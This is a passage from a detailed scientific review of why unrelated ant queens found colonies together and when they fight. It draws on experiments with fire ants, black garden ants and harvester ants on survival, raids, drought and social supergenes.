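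The offspring are not shared equally either. In *Unequal partitioning of reproduction and investment between cooperating queens* (1997), Bernasconi, Krieger and Keller used DNA markers to identify the mothers of workers and larvae in 27 fire ant colonies, each founded by two queens of equal starting weight. The queen who had lost less weight nevertheless had more offspring, about 16 of those sampled compared with 12 for her partner.

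As a check, the researchers paired queens who had founded alone, matching them on paper by starting weight. In these pairs, the queen who lost less weight had raised 11 pupae and the other had raised 20. A fire ant queen who founds alone generally raises more offspring if she loses more weight, whereas in a shared nest one queen loses more weight and the other has more of the offspring. It is unclear how the second queen does this. She may eat more of the shared eggs and use them to produce her own, which would work even if queens cannot tell whose eggs are whose. Or her partner may lay more of the trophic eggs, which serve only as food.

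### Which queen survives

So queens do hold back reserves when they nest with other queens. Whether they are preparing for the fight depends on whether those reserves help them win, which is hard to test because the traits that might decide a fight tend to be correlated. Large queens are often heavy, and they lay slightly more eggs.

Teggers and colleagues dealt with this by matching queens. They counted the brood of 231 queens on day 17 and measured their bodies soon afterwards. They then formed 35 pairs with equal body size in which one queen had about twice as much brood as the other, and 33 pairs with equal brood in which one queen was clearly larger. They replaced each pair's brood with 25 pupae from field colonies, so neither queen had daughters among the workers. The table shows the results beside those for fire ants, excluding pairs that did not end with exactly one survivor.

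| Experiment | How one queen differed from the other | How often she was the survivor |
|---|---|---|
| Teggers and colleagues, black garden ant | She had about twice as much brood | 21 of 28 pairs |
| Teggers and colleagues, black garden ant | She was larger | 17 of 27 pairs |
| Bernasconi and colleagues, fire ant | She was heavier just before workers emerged | 21 of 27 pairs |
| Bernasconi and Keller, fire ant | She was heavier because the researchers had fed her mealworms | 10 of 26 pairs |
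| Bernasconi and Keller, fire ant | She was heavier because she had spent founding in a group, not alone | 47 of 103 pairs |

Teggers and colleagues conclude that fecundity decides the outcome and size does not. The evidence for fecundity is sound for their pairs, since the more fecund queen won 21 times in 28, which would be unlikely by luck. The evidence against size is weaker. The larger queen won 17 times in 27, which is compatible with no effect of size but also with an effect as large as that of fecundity, and the two results do not differ reliably from each other. The researchers also did not watch the fights begin, so some of the less fertile queens may have been in worse health.

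In fire ants, the queen who is heavier when the workers emerge usually survives if the weight difference arose while the two queens lived together. When experimenters created the difference, by feeding one queen or raising her in a group, the heavier queen survived no more often than expected by chance. Extra weight therefore does not seem to cause a queen to survive.

Bernasconi and Keller examined whether the queens' build was the cause. Within a pair, the queen who lost less weight had a slightly wider head, 1.41 millimetres against 1.39. When they moved such queens in with new partners, the difference in head width predicted who survived, but the difference in weight did not. A difference of 0.02 millimetres is hardly enough to decide a fight, so head width is presumably a marker for some other kind of strength. The larger the difference in head width, the less weight the larger queen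 lost, which suggests that queens assess each other early and that the stronger one then uses less of her reserves.

These experiments suggest that better odds let a queen save her reserves, whereas in the invented example of holding back, saving her reserves raised her odds. Saving may still benefit her, because she runs less risk of starving if the first workers are slow to find food, and she may be more fertile later.

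One result does suggest that investing heavily in the brood is dangerous for a queen. Adams and Balas (1999), in *Worker discrimination among queens in newly founded colonies of the fire ant*, kept some queens temporarily at a higher temperature, which made them invest in their brood faster and lose weight faster. Workers later attacked and killed those queens more often. Heat may have harmed the queens in other ways, but workers, rather than rival queens, may penalise a queen who has invested too much.

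In fire ant nests, the likely loser is often recognisable before anyone attacks her. The future winner sits on top of the brood pile, while the loser is usually outside the chamber, away from the winner and the workers. Manfredini, Riba-Grognuz and colleagues (2013), in *Sociogenomics of Cooperation and Conflict during Colony Founding in the Fire Ant*, compared gene activity in both kinds of queen shortly after the first workers emerged. Of 9,388 gene transcripts, only 43 differed between winners and losers, while 3,192 distinguished both from queens who had founded alone. They also gave queens new partners at the end of founding to turn likely winners into losers and the reverse. Switching partners affected gene activity much more than the rank a queen started or finished with. Winners are thus not a distinct type of queen, and a queen's rank can change with her partner.

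### What starts the fight

One queen is likely to kill the other at some point in the several weeks after the first workers emerge, though the usual account is that they fight at emergence. In the 27 fire ant colonies that Bernasconi and colleagues followed, one queen killed the other between 5 and 26 days after emergence, with a median of 11 days, by which time the average colony had 30 adult workers. In the black garden ant growth experiment, one queen had died in five of the 15 pairs, between days 37 and 49, and in the other ten pairs both were still alive on day 53.

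Adams and Balas come closest to testing whether the workers set off the fight. When queens could reach each other, the presence of workers stimulated them to fight. The cause could be the workers' smell, their activity or the way they treat the queens.

Workers also attack queens. Adams and Balas separated two fire ant queens with a metal screen that workers could pass through but queens could not. Soon after the first workers matured, they often attacked one of the queens, and the queens they attacked tended to die. When all the workers were daughters of one queen, they bit her only slightly less than the other queen. A queen's condition, and whether she had recently been isolated, mattered more than kinship.

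Balas and Adams (1996), in *The dissolution of cooperative groups*, had already found that fire ant queens who had produced more workers were no more likely to survive, and neither were queens who were the mothers of all the workers in the nest. When screens separated the queens, workers usually killed the one farther from the brood. Bernasconi and colleagues object that the comparison of more and less productive queens rested on only 14 colonies, too few to reveal a moderate advantage. In 18 of their own 27 colonies, the survivor had more offspring than the loser. However, the experiment in which one queen was the mother of every worker does not depend on those 14 colonies, and its result agrees with the weak preference that Adams and Balas saw.

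Researchers disagree about how much workers influence which queens survive. Bernasconi and Strassmann think workers play a small part, because fights between fire ant queens are conspicuous. Holman and colleagues think workers play a larger part in black garden ants. In their experiment, the queens that were not killed had more of certain waxy compounds on their skin, which are linked to a queen's reproductive maturity and, more weakly, to her output. Holman and colleagues suggest that workers use this scent to spare the productive queen.

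Holman told Live Science that workers may need several days of biting and spraying acid to kill a queen, and that occasionally "they are so revved up that they kill all the queens". Screens kept the queens from fighting in the fire ant experiments, so those experiments show that workers can pick out and kill a queen, but not how often they do so when the queens can fight first.

Queens can attack each other even without workers. In *Onset of fights and mutual assessment in ant founding queens*, Berthelot, Ramon Portugal and Jeanson put a live black garden ant queen in a small arena with a freshly killed one, with no workers present, and recorded for five minutes whether she attacked. Using a dead opponent let them observe one queen's decision without the other fighting back. Half of the queens had spent a month at 5°C, which delayed their egg-laying and left them less fertile. More fertile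 queens attacked less fertile rivals about twice as often as the reverse. The scent associated with fertility predicted both which queens attacked and which were attacked. Body size and fat predicted neither, and the more fertile queens had less than half the fat of the others.

These queens had lived alone for a month before they met, which is not how associations form, and Berthelot and colleagues suspect that this is why they were so aggressive. But the experiment still shows that a queen can attack in response to the other's condition alone. It also gives little support to the idea that she waits to attack until her reserves are larger than the other queen's.

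Some queens die long before there are workers that could provoke fighting. In Bernasconi and Keller's largest experiment, 77 of 208 newly assembled fire ant pairs lost one queen before workers emerged or ended with both dead. The researchers had rearranged these pairs and their brood, so stress may have caused some of the deaths. Bernasconi and Strassmann report that in groups of four fire ant queens, early deaths were more frequent when the queens started out heavier. Starvation should kill heavier queens less often, and the two researchers attribute the pattern to early aggression. Researchers have also watched queens of *Formica podzolica*, a relative of wood ants, fight to the death before any workers emerged.

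When Teggers and colleagues ended their survival experiments, both queens were still alive in 7 of the 35 pairs matched for size and 5 of the 33 matched for fecundity, though some of these pairs might have fought later. Such pairs seem to be rarer in fire ants. Bernasconi and Keller set aside 77 pairs with early or double deaths and 26 with a genetic defect in the brood, and by day 60 one queen had killed the other in 103 of the remaining 105. They also excluded the two pairs without a killing, so their survival figures apply only to pairs in which both queens lived until workers emerged and one then killed the other by day 60.

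None of these researchers changed the date of worker emergence to see whether the timing of the fight changed too. Such a test would be informative because workers emerge at about the same time that food first enters the nest and the queens' reserves are largely gone. Laboratory routine makes these changes even harder to separate, since researchers generally start feeding a colony when its first workers emerge. These experiments therefore cannot distinguish the effect of the workers' arrival from that of competition for food, one of the older explanations of the fight.

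The test could be done with existing methods. Temperature alone greatly changes how fast brood develops. When Tschinkel dug up nests he had buried in Florida, 57 per cent of the brood in shallow, sunny soil were already adult workers, compared with 11 per cent in deeper, shaded soil. But he ended the experiment before the killing started, and warmth would speed up the queens as well as the brood. Swapping brood would avoid that problem. Queens usually accept foreign young before their own workers emerge, so one could give some pairs pupae that are about to hatch in the first week, give others only eggs, and feed all of them alike. If the early workers brought early fights, that would favour the view that queens fight once they no longer need each other, while fights at the usual time would be better explained by an internal clock in the queens.

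### What nests without raiders leave out

The nests in these experiments had no hostile neighbours, yet the queens mostly kept the peace for weeks and then usually fought. Queens therefore do not need an outside danger to pass before they fight. Danger may still have shaped the behaviour, since queens could be responding to a cue, such as the presence of workers, that natural selection linked to fighting over many generations when raids were common. An experiment can identify the cue without showing why queens evolved to respond to it by fighting.

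Experiments on nests without intruders also cannot show whether a threat would delay the killing. Testing this would require comparing nests exposed to raiders with nests protected from them and recording when each lost its queens. A second queen helps repel intruders, and that part of her value disappears if none come. Queens may therefore fight sooner in the laboratory than in the field, or in more nests.

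A sealed tube also prevents the losing queen from leaving. In the field study *Effects of Foundress Number on Brood Raids and Queen Survival*, queens moved to new nests and displaced the residents after nearly 30 per cent of raids. Once Adams and Tschinkel accounted for these moves and the deaths that followed, fire ant queens from groups of four survived substantially better than solitary queens, but queens from pairs did not, and most laboratory experiments on who wins the fight used pairs.

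## Field studies: what the queens are allied against

In the field, a founding queen faces brood raids by young colonies, attacks by established ones, and takeovers by queens who have lost their own nests. The soil may also dry out, or a poor genetic match with her mate may cause her to produce many sterile sons. Biologists have proposed each of these dangers as a reason queens found nests together. Under the joining rule, a danger explains the association only if having a partner raises a queen's own chance of being the survivor.

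### Raids between young fire ant colonies

Raiding has the best field evidence, though nearly all of it comes from the fire ant *Solenopsis invicta* in the United States. The estimate that raids can remove more than 90 per cent of young nests comes from Tschinkel's 1992 field studies. In one tangled raid, at least 80 colonies were reduced to two. *The Reproductive Biology of Fire Ant Societies* (Tschinkel 1998) reports that about 80 per cent of founding nests fail before the raids begin. On one empty plot of 1,200 square metres, 10,000 to 20,000 queens tried to found colonies, and four years later the plot had fewer than a dozen mature colonies.

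If queens group together against raids, they should form larger groups where more of them land, because crowding brings raids. In *Colony Founding by Pleometrosis in the Fire Ant, Solenopsis invicta*, Tschinkel and Howard (1983) ringed plots of 25 square metres on a bare building site with crude oil, which queens rarely cross, and scattered 5, 20, 80 or 320 newly mated queens on each. A 64-fold increase in the number of queens on a plot produced a 2.19-fold increase in the number of queens per nest.

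That could be a response to danger, but it could also happen because queens bump into one another more often. When the researchers released 26 queens one at a time into an arena with 26 chambers, the queens spread out at random, but when they released 26 together, the queens clumped strongly. Fire ant queens also don't seem to stop joining a group once it reaches a useful size. Field workers have found as many as 30 in a single chamber, yet in the laboratory groups of five did best and groups of 15 never raised a worker. Tschinkel and Howard suggest that the species is too sparse in its native Brazil for selection to have acted against oversized groups.

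Crowding brings raids. For *Density-Dependent Competition in Fire Ants*, Adams and Tschinkel (1995) raised 2,284 colonies from single queens and planted them in grids at different spacings. No colonies raided when planted 120 centimetres apart, 8 per cent did at 60 centimetres (about the average spacing in a large natural cohort), and 69 per cent did at 13 centimetres. Colonies at the closest spacing lasted a median of 6 days after planting, compared with 22 days at 40 centimetres.

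The same two researchers also varied the number of queens in the experiments for *Effects of Foundress Number on Brood Raids and Queen Survival*. Raiding increased with crowding and with the number of queens per nest, which together accounted for 78 per cent of the variation between plots. Joint founding therefore adds to the danger it protects against, much as Bartz and Hölldobler had proposed for honeypot ants.

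They then measured how partners affect each queen's chance of survival. They painted the queens, planted colonies in pairs five centimetres apart inside a plastic ring, and dug them up two or three days later to see which had won. Colonies with two queens beat colonies with one in 23 of 35 contests, and colonies with four beat colonies with one in 30 of 31. Since only one queen per nest would eventually live, the researchers divided each colony's chance of winning by its number of queens. A queen from a pair had a 33 per cent chance of survival and her solitary rival 34 per cent, so having one partner did not help her. A queen from a group of four had a 24 per cent chance, while her solitary rival had 3 per cent.

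These figures probably overstate how well groups of four do. The researchers discarded any group that lost a queen after the first week in the tube, so the results leave out the early deaths that are common in larger groups. The ring and the tiny distance also made raids much more likely than at ordinary spacings. In larger plots of 16 or 20 colonies, nests with two or three queens fared no better during the raiding period than nests with one.

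It is also unclear how much raiding matters in other species. Brown (2000), in *From the laboratory to the field*, noted that nobody had yet reported raids between young colonies in the field in any jointly founding ant except the fire ant. The fire ant is an invader in North America, where it settles disturbed land at high density with no mature colonies nearby, and Brown thought raids were probably rare in its native range. He proposed that a larger first workforce helps a young colony mainly by finding more food.

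### Established colonies and homeless queens

Adams and Tschinkel cleared the mature colonies from their fields, partly with boiling water, before they planted anything. They accept that most queens probably land in the territory of a mature colony, whose workers are likely to kill more of them than raids do. A partner may help against this danger by fighting as well as by producing workers. Tschinkel reports that Jerome and Adams found groups of queens more likely than lone queens to survive an attack by workers in the field, and Jerome, McInnes and Adams published a study of this group defence in 1998. However, a group of four would need a more than fourfold gain in survival, and "more likely" falls well short of showing that.

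The location of young nests gives little support to the idea that queens group together against adult colonies. Bartz and Hölldobler found the honeypot ants' founding nests in patches far from existing colonies. In the desert harvester *Messor pergandei*, also called *Veromessor*, David Pfennig found more queens per nest farther from adult colonies, according to Johnson (2020), *Desiccation limits recruitment in the pleometrotic desert seed‐harvester ant Veromessor pergandei*. If queens grouped together to resist adult colonies, we would expect larger groups near those colonies, although adult workers may have thinned out the groups nearby.

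Raids also create usurpers. *Intraspecific Usurpation of Incipient Fire Ant Colonies* (Balas and Adams, 1997) describes how queens deserted by their workers may leave home and try to take over another nest by force. In the density experiments, one queen marked with yellow paint lost her brood to a neighbouring nest at 9.44 one morning. By 10.07 she was digging at the raiders' entrance while two workers held her by the legs. Shortly before noon she tried another nest. Two days later the researchers dug her out of a third, where she was the only queen and had 67 workers. On the crowded plots in that experiment, 30 per cent of the nests with a live queen held a queen from elsewhere, compared with 9 per cent on the sparse plots.

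A usurping queen is more likely to take over a nest if her workers have entered it first. When researchers put a queen into a strange nest and one queen survived, the newcomer won in 13 of 37 cases if her workers were already inside, and in 2 of 37 if they were not. A living partner helps a resident queen keep usurpers out, so if a common enemy holds queens together anywhere, it should do so here. Yet the residents kill one another during the same weeks that usurpers arrive.

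### Drought and a disputed advantage in the desert

Two field experiments on the desert harvester ant, both at the same Arizona site, contradict each other. In 1995 Pfennig reported that nests with two queens survived no better and lasted no longer than nests with one, and he saw no raids despite watching intensively. Raczkowski found that nests with three queens survived better and lasted longer than nests with one. Raczkowski also saw raids, as Johnson did later, so Brown's objection no longer holds for this species.

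The results may differ because one experiment used two queens and the other three. Fire ants also gained nothing from one partner and a good deal from three. Both groups were small for this harvester, whose natural groups often have three to seven queens. The difference may also be due to chance, because so few nests survive in any group that a small experiment can easily miss a real difference or produce a false one. Johnson calls for large samples over several years. Even if Raczkowski's result is right, it does not prove that a queen benefits from joining, because the advantage may have been less than threefold.

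The weather may matter more than either of these. Johnson searched for new colonies in 20 of the years between 1991 and 2019 and found them in only four. In three of those four, rainfall was above average both before and after the end of March, and in the other a heavy mid-June rain came in time. In a dry year nearly every nest fails, whether it has one queen or several, so an experiment that year is unlikely to reveal any advantage of having several. It is hard to fix this by watering the soil, because wet patches attract fire ants that kill the queens.

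Johnson also measured how fast the queens dry out. Queens he dug up in 1999, about 12 days after their mating flight, had lost more than half of the water they could lose before dying. He then put 900 queens into bottles of soil, alone or in groups of three or five, and varied how much water the bottles received. Grouping improved survival most in the bottles that received no extra water.

Johnson doubts that queens found colonies together to keep from drying out, despite this apparent evidence. Queens in very dry soil raise few young, and in years that dry no new colonies appear anyway. He argues that grouping helps in wet years, because a larger first brood can dig below the hot surface layer sooner. He infers this from rainfall records and laboratory growth, and did not compare single and grouped nests in the field during a wet year. The species' geography is consistent with his argument.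 In southeastern California, founding changes from solitary to joint over a narrow zone as rainfall declines and colonies become sparser. Competition between colonies should instead favour groups where colonies are dense.

### Insurance against a bad match

Inbreeding is a danger from inside the nest. A fertilised ant egg normally becomes a female, but in some species it becomes a male, usually a sterile one, if it carries two identical copies of a sex-determining gene. If a queen's mate shares one of her versions of the gene, about half of the eggs that should become workers become these males instead. Such matings are common in invading populations, which descend from a few founders and have little genetic variety.

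Lenancker, Hoffmann and colleagues (2019), in *Strategies of the invasive tropical fire ant (Solenopsis geminata) to minimize inbreeding costs*, found such males in 8 of 10 field colonies in northern Australia. Some 5 to 10 per cent of queens in their laboratory nests produced them, and colonies with a badly matched queen raised fewer workers. Groups of three or five queens raised five to seven times as many pupae as lone queens, so a badly matched queen in a group could rely on her partners' workers.

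The researchers found evidence of the problem in the field but tested the remedy only in tubes. They ended the experiment on day 24, about when the first workers emerge. At least five of the ten field colonies probably had more than one queen, so joint founding in this population may lead to lasting cohabitation more often than to a final fight.

### Whether the fight waits for the danger to pass

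If queens stay together only because of raiders, they should not fight until the raids stop. If they stay together only while they are useful to each other, they should start fighting once workers arrive, whether or not raids continue. Stamps and Vinson (1991) recorded the timing of both raiding and queen loss in *Raiding in newly founded colonies of Solenopsis invicta Buren*. They placed 84 laboratory colonies side by side in pairs, and raiding merged each pair into one colony. Four days later, 23 of the 42 merged colonies still had two queens. By day 60, 38 had only one.

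| Event in fire ants | When it happened | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| First workers start to kill surplus queens (Tschinkel and Howard) | About 25 days after the mating flight | General estimate |
| Raids (Adams and Tschinkel) | 1 to 8 days after planting, with medians of 2 to 5 days | Field plots |
| Merged colonies lose their second queen (Stamps and Vinson) | Often after day 4, usually by day 60 | Laboratory, after raids |
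| One of two founding queens kills the other (Bernasconi and colleagues) | 5 to 26 days after worker emergence, with a median of 11 | Laboratory, no raids |
| Colonies fight over territory instead of raiding (Adams and Tschinkel) | By 10 weeks after worker emergence | Field plots |

The table suggests that raids usually start before the killing. Tschinkel describes the same order in his review, with queens fighting each other in nests that have survived the raids. It is therefore doubtful that queens typically turn on each other at the height of the raids. In the planted plots, raiding ended after about eight days, so a typical fight, at day 11, would come just after the last raid. But natural raids can last for weeks and involve dozens of nests, so where young colonies are crowded, many queens must be fighting while raiding continues.

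The dates are too imprecise to settle the question, partly because the researchers counted from different starting points. In *Effects of Foundress Number on Brood Raids and Queen Survival*, the colonies were put in the ground five to eight weeks after the mating flights. Some of their workers may have been adults for days by then, so the raids may have come longer after emergence, and closer to the fights, than the table implies. Larger groups also take longer to reduce to one queen. By contrast, in a 1972 study by Markin and colleagues that Tschinkel and Howard cite, every nest was down to one queen by the end of the founding period, before raiding could start.

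Winning a raid also makes the two explanations hard to tell apart. Some victorious colonies gain more than 1,000 workers within a few weeks, many times what their queens could have raised. The colony is then safer from its neighbours and has less need of a second queen, so either explanation could account for a fight between the queens. If two companies split just after beating a shared rival, the cause would be unclear for the same reason.

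Dangers that outlast the raids are a better test. When fire ant queens fight, their colonies still face territorial battles, and colonies that are too small when cold weather arrives die in the winter. In the desert harvester, the main danger is still increasing when the queens fight. Johnson's queens produced their first workers after about 34 days at 30°C, and after about 80 days in a cooler room. Counting from mating flights in February and March, workers should emerge between late March and mid-June. Colonies at the Arizona site are reduced to one queen after that, while the soil is still drying and before the July rains. These harvester dates are calculated from laboratory growth rates, and nobody observed the fights in the field.

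The evidence is therefore fairly strong that queens start fighting before the colony is safe, but weak that they fight when raiding is at its worst. The queens' loss of usefulness explains the timing better than the passing of a threat, especially since laboratory pairs that never met a raider also fought. To establish the order of raiding and fighting in fire ants, researchers would have to mark the queens in wild nests and dig up some of the nests every few days throughout the raiding weeks. Adams and Tschinkel dug up their painted queens after two or three days, too early to see most of the killing.

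## Populations where unrelated queens stay together

If queens fight because they no longer need one another, queens that still need one another should not fight. Researchers can test this in the few ant populations with primary polygyny, where unrelated founding queens go on to share the mature colony.

*Ecological Drivers and Reproductive Consequences of Queen Cooperation* (Haney 2017) reviews the known cases of unrelated queens staying together. Biologists found the first in 1981, when they dug up a colony of the leafcutter *Atta texana* that was about two years old and had 16 queens. Older records probably miss others, because people digging for a queen tended to stop once they had one. There is now good evidence for about a dozen species, each of which also has single-queen populations. Even the honeypot ant *Myrmecocystus mimicus*, in which Bartz and Hölldobler described the reduction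 to one queen, has an Arizona population where unrelated queens share mature colonies. Whatever makes an association last must therefore vary within a species.

The best-studied case is the California harvester ant, *Pogonomyrmex californicus*. *Distribution and origin of intraspecific social variation in the California harvester ant* describes single-queen colonies as the norm in most populations and probably the original condition. Haney found several queens in 14 of 18 mature colonies at Pine Valley, in San Diego County, but in only 3 of 17 at Lake Henshaw, about 50 kilometres away. At a site between them, 14 of 21 colonies had several queens. The weather is similar at all three sites, so temperature and rainfall are unlikely to explain the difference.

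### Partners who stay useful

In *Cooperation among unrelated ant queens provides persistent growth and survival benefits* (2021), Ostwald, Guo and colleagues collected newly mated queens at Pine Valley and set up 30 nests with one queen, 30 with two and 30 with four. They gave the ants as much seed as they could eat and counted them regularly for ten months.

| Founding queens | Colonies alive after ten months | Share alive, divided by number of queens | Average day on which a colony reached ten workers |
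|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 30 | 0.10 | 184 |
| 2 | 20 of 30 | 0.33 | 102 |
| 4 | 26 of 30 | 0.22 | 70 |

The third column gives *s*(*n*)/*n* from the joining rule, with survival to ten months as a proxy for success. Even if only one queen in each nest ever reproduced, a queen's chance of success was more than three times as high with one partner as it was alone, and more than twice as high with three partners. Each queen did best in a pair, yet nests at Pine Valley hold about four queens on average. That fits the conflict between residents and newcomers, since an outsider with a 0.10 chance alone gains by joining a nest where her chance is 0.22.

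These queens did not fight until only one was left. If they had, at most 33 per cent of the queens from pairs and 22 per cent of those from groups of four could have survived. Instead, queens from groups of four survived better than queens from pairs.

A gain from joining cannot by itself explain why these queens live together peacefully, because fire ant queens in groups of four also gain from joining and then kill one another. By the earlier arithmetic, neither queen gains from a fight if having both alive after worker emergence at least doubles the colony's chances. Over the ten months, colonies with two queens survived 6.7 times as often as colonies with one. This overall advantage is the advantage up to worker emergence multiplied by the advantage afterwards, so the later advantage was more than twofold unless pairs were over 3.3 times as likely as lone queens to reach emergence. Ostwald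 and colleagues report that lone queens died fastest several weeks after their first workers appeared, which makes a large later advantage plausible.

The comparison probably overstates how much a queen would lose by killing her partner. A queen who did so when the workers emerged would keep the workers both had raised, and would be better off than a queen who had been alone from the start. The lone queens also came from a population where queens seldom found colonies alone, and generations of joint founding may have made them poor at it. In that case, joint founding would partly explain their high death rate.

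The nests held no raiders or predators, the food was a few centimetres away, and there was no soil to dig. Queens still benefited from having a partner, even without the dangers that biologists usually think partners guard against. Ostwald and colleagues suggest that mutual grooming may remove pathogens, and that queens save energy by sharing the egg-laying. Queens in groups did produce fewer workers each than lone queens.

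Clark, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperation by harvester ant queens brings direct energetic benefits during colony founding*, measured another saving, finding that queens in pairs used 14 per cent less energy per gram than queens alone. Differences in movement did not explain this. Before their first workers emerged, paired queens needed 1.5 times the energy in their stored fat, so they had to forage for the rest. A lone queen who used energy at the higher rate throughout would need about 1.74 times the energy in her fat. Having a partner would therefore cut the energy each queen must forage for by about a third and spare her some dangerous trips. But queens from the solitary-founding population saved just as much in pairs, so the saving gives any queen of this species a reason to want company and does not explain why only some tolerate it.

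Foraging might also make partners harder to replace. California harvester queens go out for food, as do queens of at least four other species on Haney's list, including the desert leafcutter *Acromyrmex versicolor*. Groups often divide the work, with one queen foraging while others dig or tend the brood. When researchers stopped the forager of a leafcutter group from going out, no other queen took over and the colony died. However, this specialisation cannot be what keeps harvester queens together for life, because queens in Ostwald's colonies stayed together even as workers gradually took over the foraging.

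### What an aggressor gains and costs

Shaffer and colleagues tested whether tolerance is beneficial when some queens lack it. They set up 21 nests with one Lake Henshaw queen, 29 with one Pine Valley queen and 20 with a queen from each place. Another 30 nests held six Pine Valley queens, and 19 held five Pine Valley queens and one from Lake Henshaw. They checked every nest for two minutes a day for 60 days.

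A queen's origin explained only part of the outcome. Lake Henshaw queens outlived the five Pine Valley queens they lived with, but those five fared no worse than Pine Valley queens in groups of their own. In the mixed pairs, origin made no detectable difference. Some queens from each place attacked their companions and others never did, so the researchers reclassified the queens by behaviour. The most aggressive queen was the last survivor in 15 of the 27 nests with aggression, compared with the one in six expected by chance in a group of six. Companions clearly killed only 2 of the 35 aggressive queens. But groups with no aggressor were more likely to have a living queen at the end.

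Sorting queens by what they did during the experiment biases the first result. A queen who lives longer has more days on which an observer may see her attack, so the sorting may account for some of the aggressors' long lives. The same bias works against the second result, because groups that last longer have more time to show aggression, yet the peaceful groups lasted longer. The harm to the group is therefore the sounder finding. Fighting was far from the main cause of death, since only 46 of 229 dead queens had the severed heads or abdomens that marked a violent end.

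*Gene expression and variation in social aggression by queens* supports the claim that both aggressive and tolerant queens occur in both populations. Some queens from each population attacked, but queens from the solitary-founding population attacked more often, and conflict escalated more often when two of them met. Tolerant queens are more common at Pine Valley but not universal, so selection could change their proportion.

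Shaffer and colleagues simulated founding queens to see when selection would favour tolerance. Queens settled at random and grouped with their neighbours. Aggressive queens then fought to the death and usually beat tolerant ones, so each nest ended with either one aggressive queen or several tolerant ones. When colonies' territories overlapped, they competed in pairs until one eliminated the other. Each surviving colony produced the same number of daughters, which inherited their mothers' temperament. Tolerance took over the population only when each colony competed with neighbours over a large enough area, and the area needed was smaller where colonies were denser.

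The model by Shaffer and colleagues depends heavily on the assumption, based on other species, that a colony grows stronger with each added queen, up to six. If strength levelled off at two queens, tolerant groups would have much less to offset the aggressor's advantage.

The researchers then compared the model's prediction with the mapped colonies. Pine Valley had 11.9 colonies per hectare and Lake Henshaw 9.1, and the Pine Valley colonies were more clustered. At Pine Valley, 35 of 47 founding nests held several queens, compared with 1 of 17 at Lake Henshaw. But two sites nearly always differ in density, so a prediction about which was denser had an even chance of being correct even if the model was wrong. Shaffer and colleagues call their conclusion tentative because they studied only one population of each type. Cause could also run the other way, since a place where more young colonies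 survive will end up with more old ones.

### The price at maturity

A queen who shares a colony for life must also share its winged offspring, the young queens and males that fly off to mate. Haney hung netted traps over nests during the mating flights of 2012 to 2014 and counted the winged ants that came out. Colonies at Pine Valley invested less in winged offspring than colonies at Lake Henshaw. Haney found signs that the Pine Valley colonies may have been short of food, so this comparison cannot show what a queen loses by sharing.

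The site between the two gives a fairer comparison because single-queen and multi-queen colonies live there side by side. Over two years, both kinds invested about equally in winged offspring, so each queen in a shared colony had fewer than a queen with a colony to herself. The only offsetting benefit Haney found was that shared colonies were larger, which might help them live longer.

Ostwald's survival figures suggest how much of this loss a queen could bear. If a pair's colony has the same output as a lone queen's, each partner gets half of it, and her return is 0.67 × 0.5 = 0.33, against 0.10 for founding alone. Joining would remain the better choice until her share fell to about 15 per cent of a lone queen's output. These figures are rough, since harvester colonies take several years to begin reproducing and the survival rates come from well-fed laboratory colonies, but they show how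 a large gain early in life can outweigh a lasting loss later.

Queens in these groups don't always share equally, either. Haney used genetic markers to identify the mothers of workers and of winged offspring. Most queens contributed fairly to both, but a few produced less than their share of workers and more than their share of winged offspring. These queens relied on their partners to produce the workforce, as in the earlier example of holding back. Haney suggests that they stay rare because colonies containing such queens lose out to their neighbours, which is plausible but hasn't been tested directly.

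### Genes that set the number of queens

Queens from Pine Valley and Lake Henshaw behave differently even when researchers keep them in the same conditions, which suggests that the difference is inherited. Upbringing could still play a part, because most Pine Valley queens mature in colonies with several queens, and fire ant queens that mature in such colonies differ in weight and founding behaviour from those that mature in single-queen colonies.

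Errbii, Ernst and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary genomics of socially polymorphic populations of Pogonomyrmex californicus*, sequenced the genomes of 19 queens from Pine Valley and 16 from Lake Henshaw. They found a stretch of about eight million DNA letters that comes in two versions. In most of the genome, a parent's two copies of a chromosome swap pieces before passing to the young. The researchers looked for swaps within this stretch in 108 sons of one queen that carried both versions, and found none. Any swap would have been easy to see because ant males carry only one copy of each gene. Biologists call a block of genes that is inherited as a unit a supergene.

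About 85 per cent of the Pine Valley queens had two copies of one version, and 93 per cent of the Lake Henshaw queens had at least one copy of the other. The match is imperfect, so the block alone cannot determine how a queen founds her colony. Four other regions of the genome also differ in ways that suggest recent selection at Pine Valley.

Errbii and colleagues warn that the two populations may differ for other reasons. The populations were nearly isolated from each other until about 5,000 years ago, and chance or some unknown local condition could have produced the same pattern. Telling these explanations apart requires a population where both habits are common, but several seasons of searching had not turned up a suitable one. Haney's intermediate site had both kinds of colony, which makes it an obvious place to look again.

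Experiments on another ant come closer to proving that genes can make an association last. In the Alpine silver ant, *Formica selysi*, single-queen colonies carry only the M version of a supergene, and multi-queen colonies carry the other version, P. For *Supergene regulation of ant social organization* (2025), De Gasperin, Blacher and colleagues mated queens and males of known type in the laboratory. Some queens had only M but produced workers that inherited P from their fathers. The researchers then connected 146 pairs of young single-queen colonies with tubes and recorded whether each pair merged and kept both queens.

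Colonies were more likely to merge if the workers on both sides carried P, whatever version their mothers had. A queen connected to a colony whose workers lacked P died in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 32 per cent when the workers had inherited P from their fathers and 25 per cent when their mothers also carried it. The comparison isolates the effect of P because workers with and without it had the same type of mother and grew up in the same conditions. It also shows that workers can decide whether a second queen is accepted. This is relevant to the dispute over whether workers or rival queens end associations in other species, because a second queen whom the workers tolerate is in danger only from the other queen.

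The merged colonies differ from the harvester ants' associations because each began with one founder and merged after its workers had emerged, and because queens in wild multi-queen colonies of this species are usually relatives. P also spreads partly by favouring its own inheritance. When a mother has one copy of each version, her young fail to develop unless they inherit P. The tolerance P produces need not benefit the queens, since in the experiment queens whose workers carried P died more often than queens whose workers lacked it (about 38 per cent compared with 26 per cent).

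Fire ants have a similar supergene that also favours its own inheritance, according to *A Comprehensive Account of the Breeding Systems of the Fire Ant*. Workers without the multi-queen version kill surplus queens, while workers with it accept extra queens who also carry it. These lasting multi-queen colonies take in queens after founding, so they differ from the founding groups that end in a fight. *A Novel Supergene Controls Queen Size and Colony Social Organization* reports another case, in the red ant *Myrmica ruginodis*. None of the 69 queens in its 11 multi-queen colonies had two copies of the version typical of single-queen colonies, whereas 14 of the 20 lone queens did. The other six had the multi-queen type, so a colony of that type can still have one queen.

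Errbii and colleagues found no sign that either version of the California harvester ant's supergene kills young that lack it, although their sample of 35 queens could reveal only a strong effect. This species' queen associations are therefore better evidence than the silver ant's that unrelated queens can gain by staying together.

### Three outcomes in one desert ant

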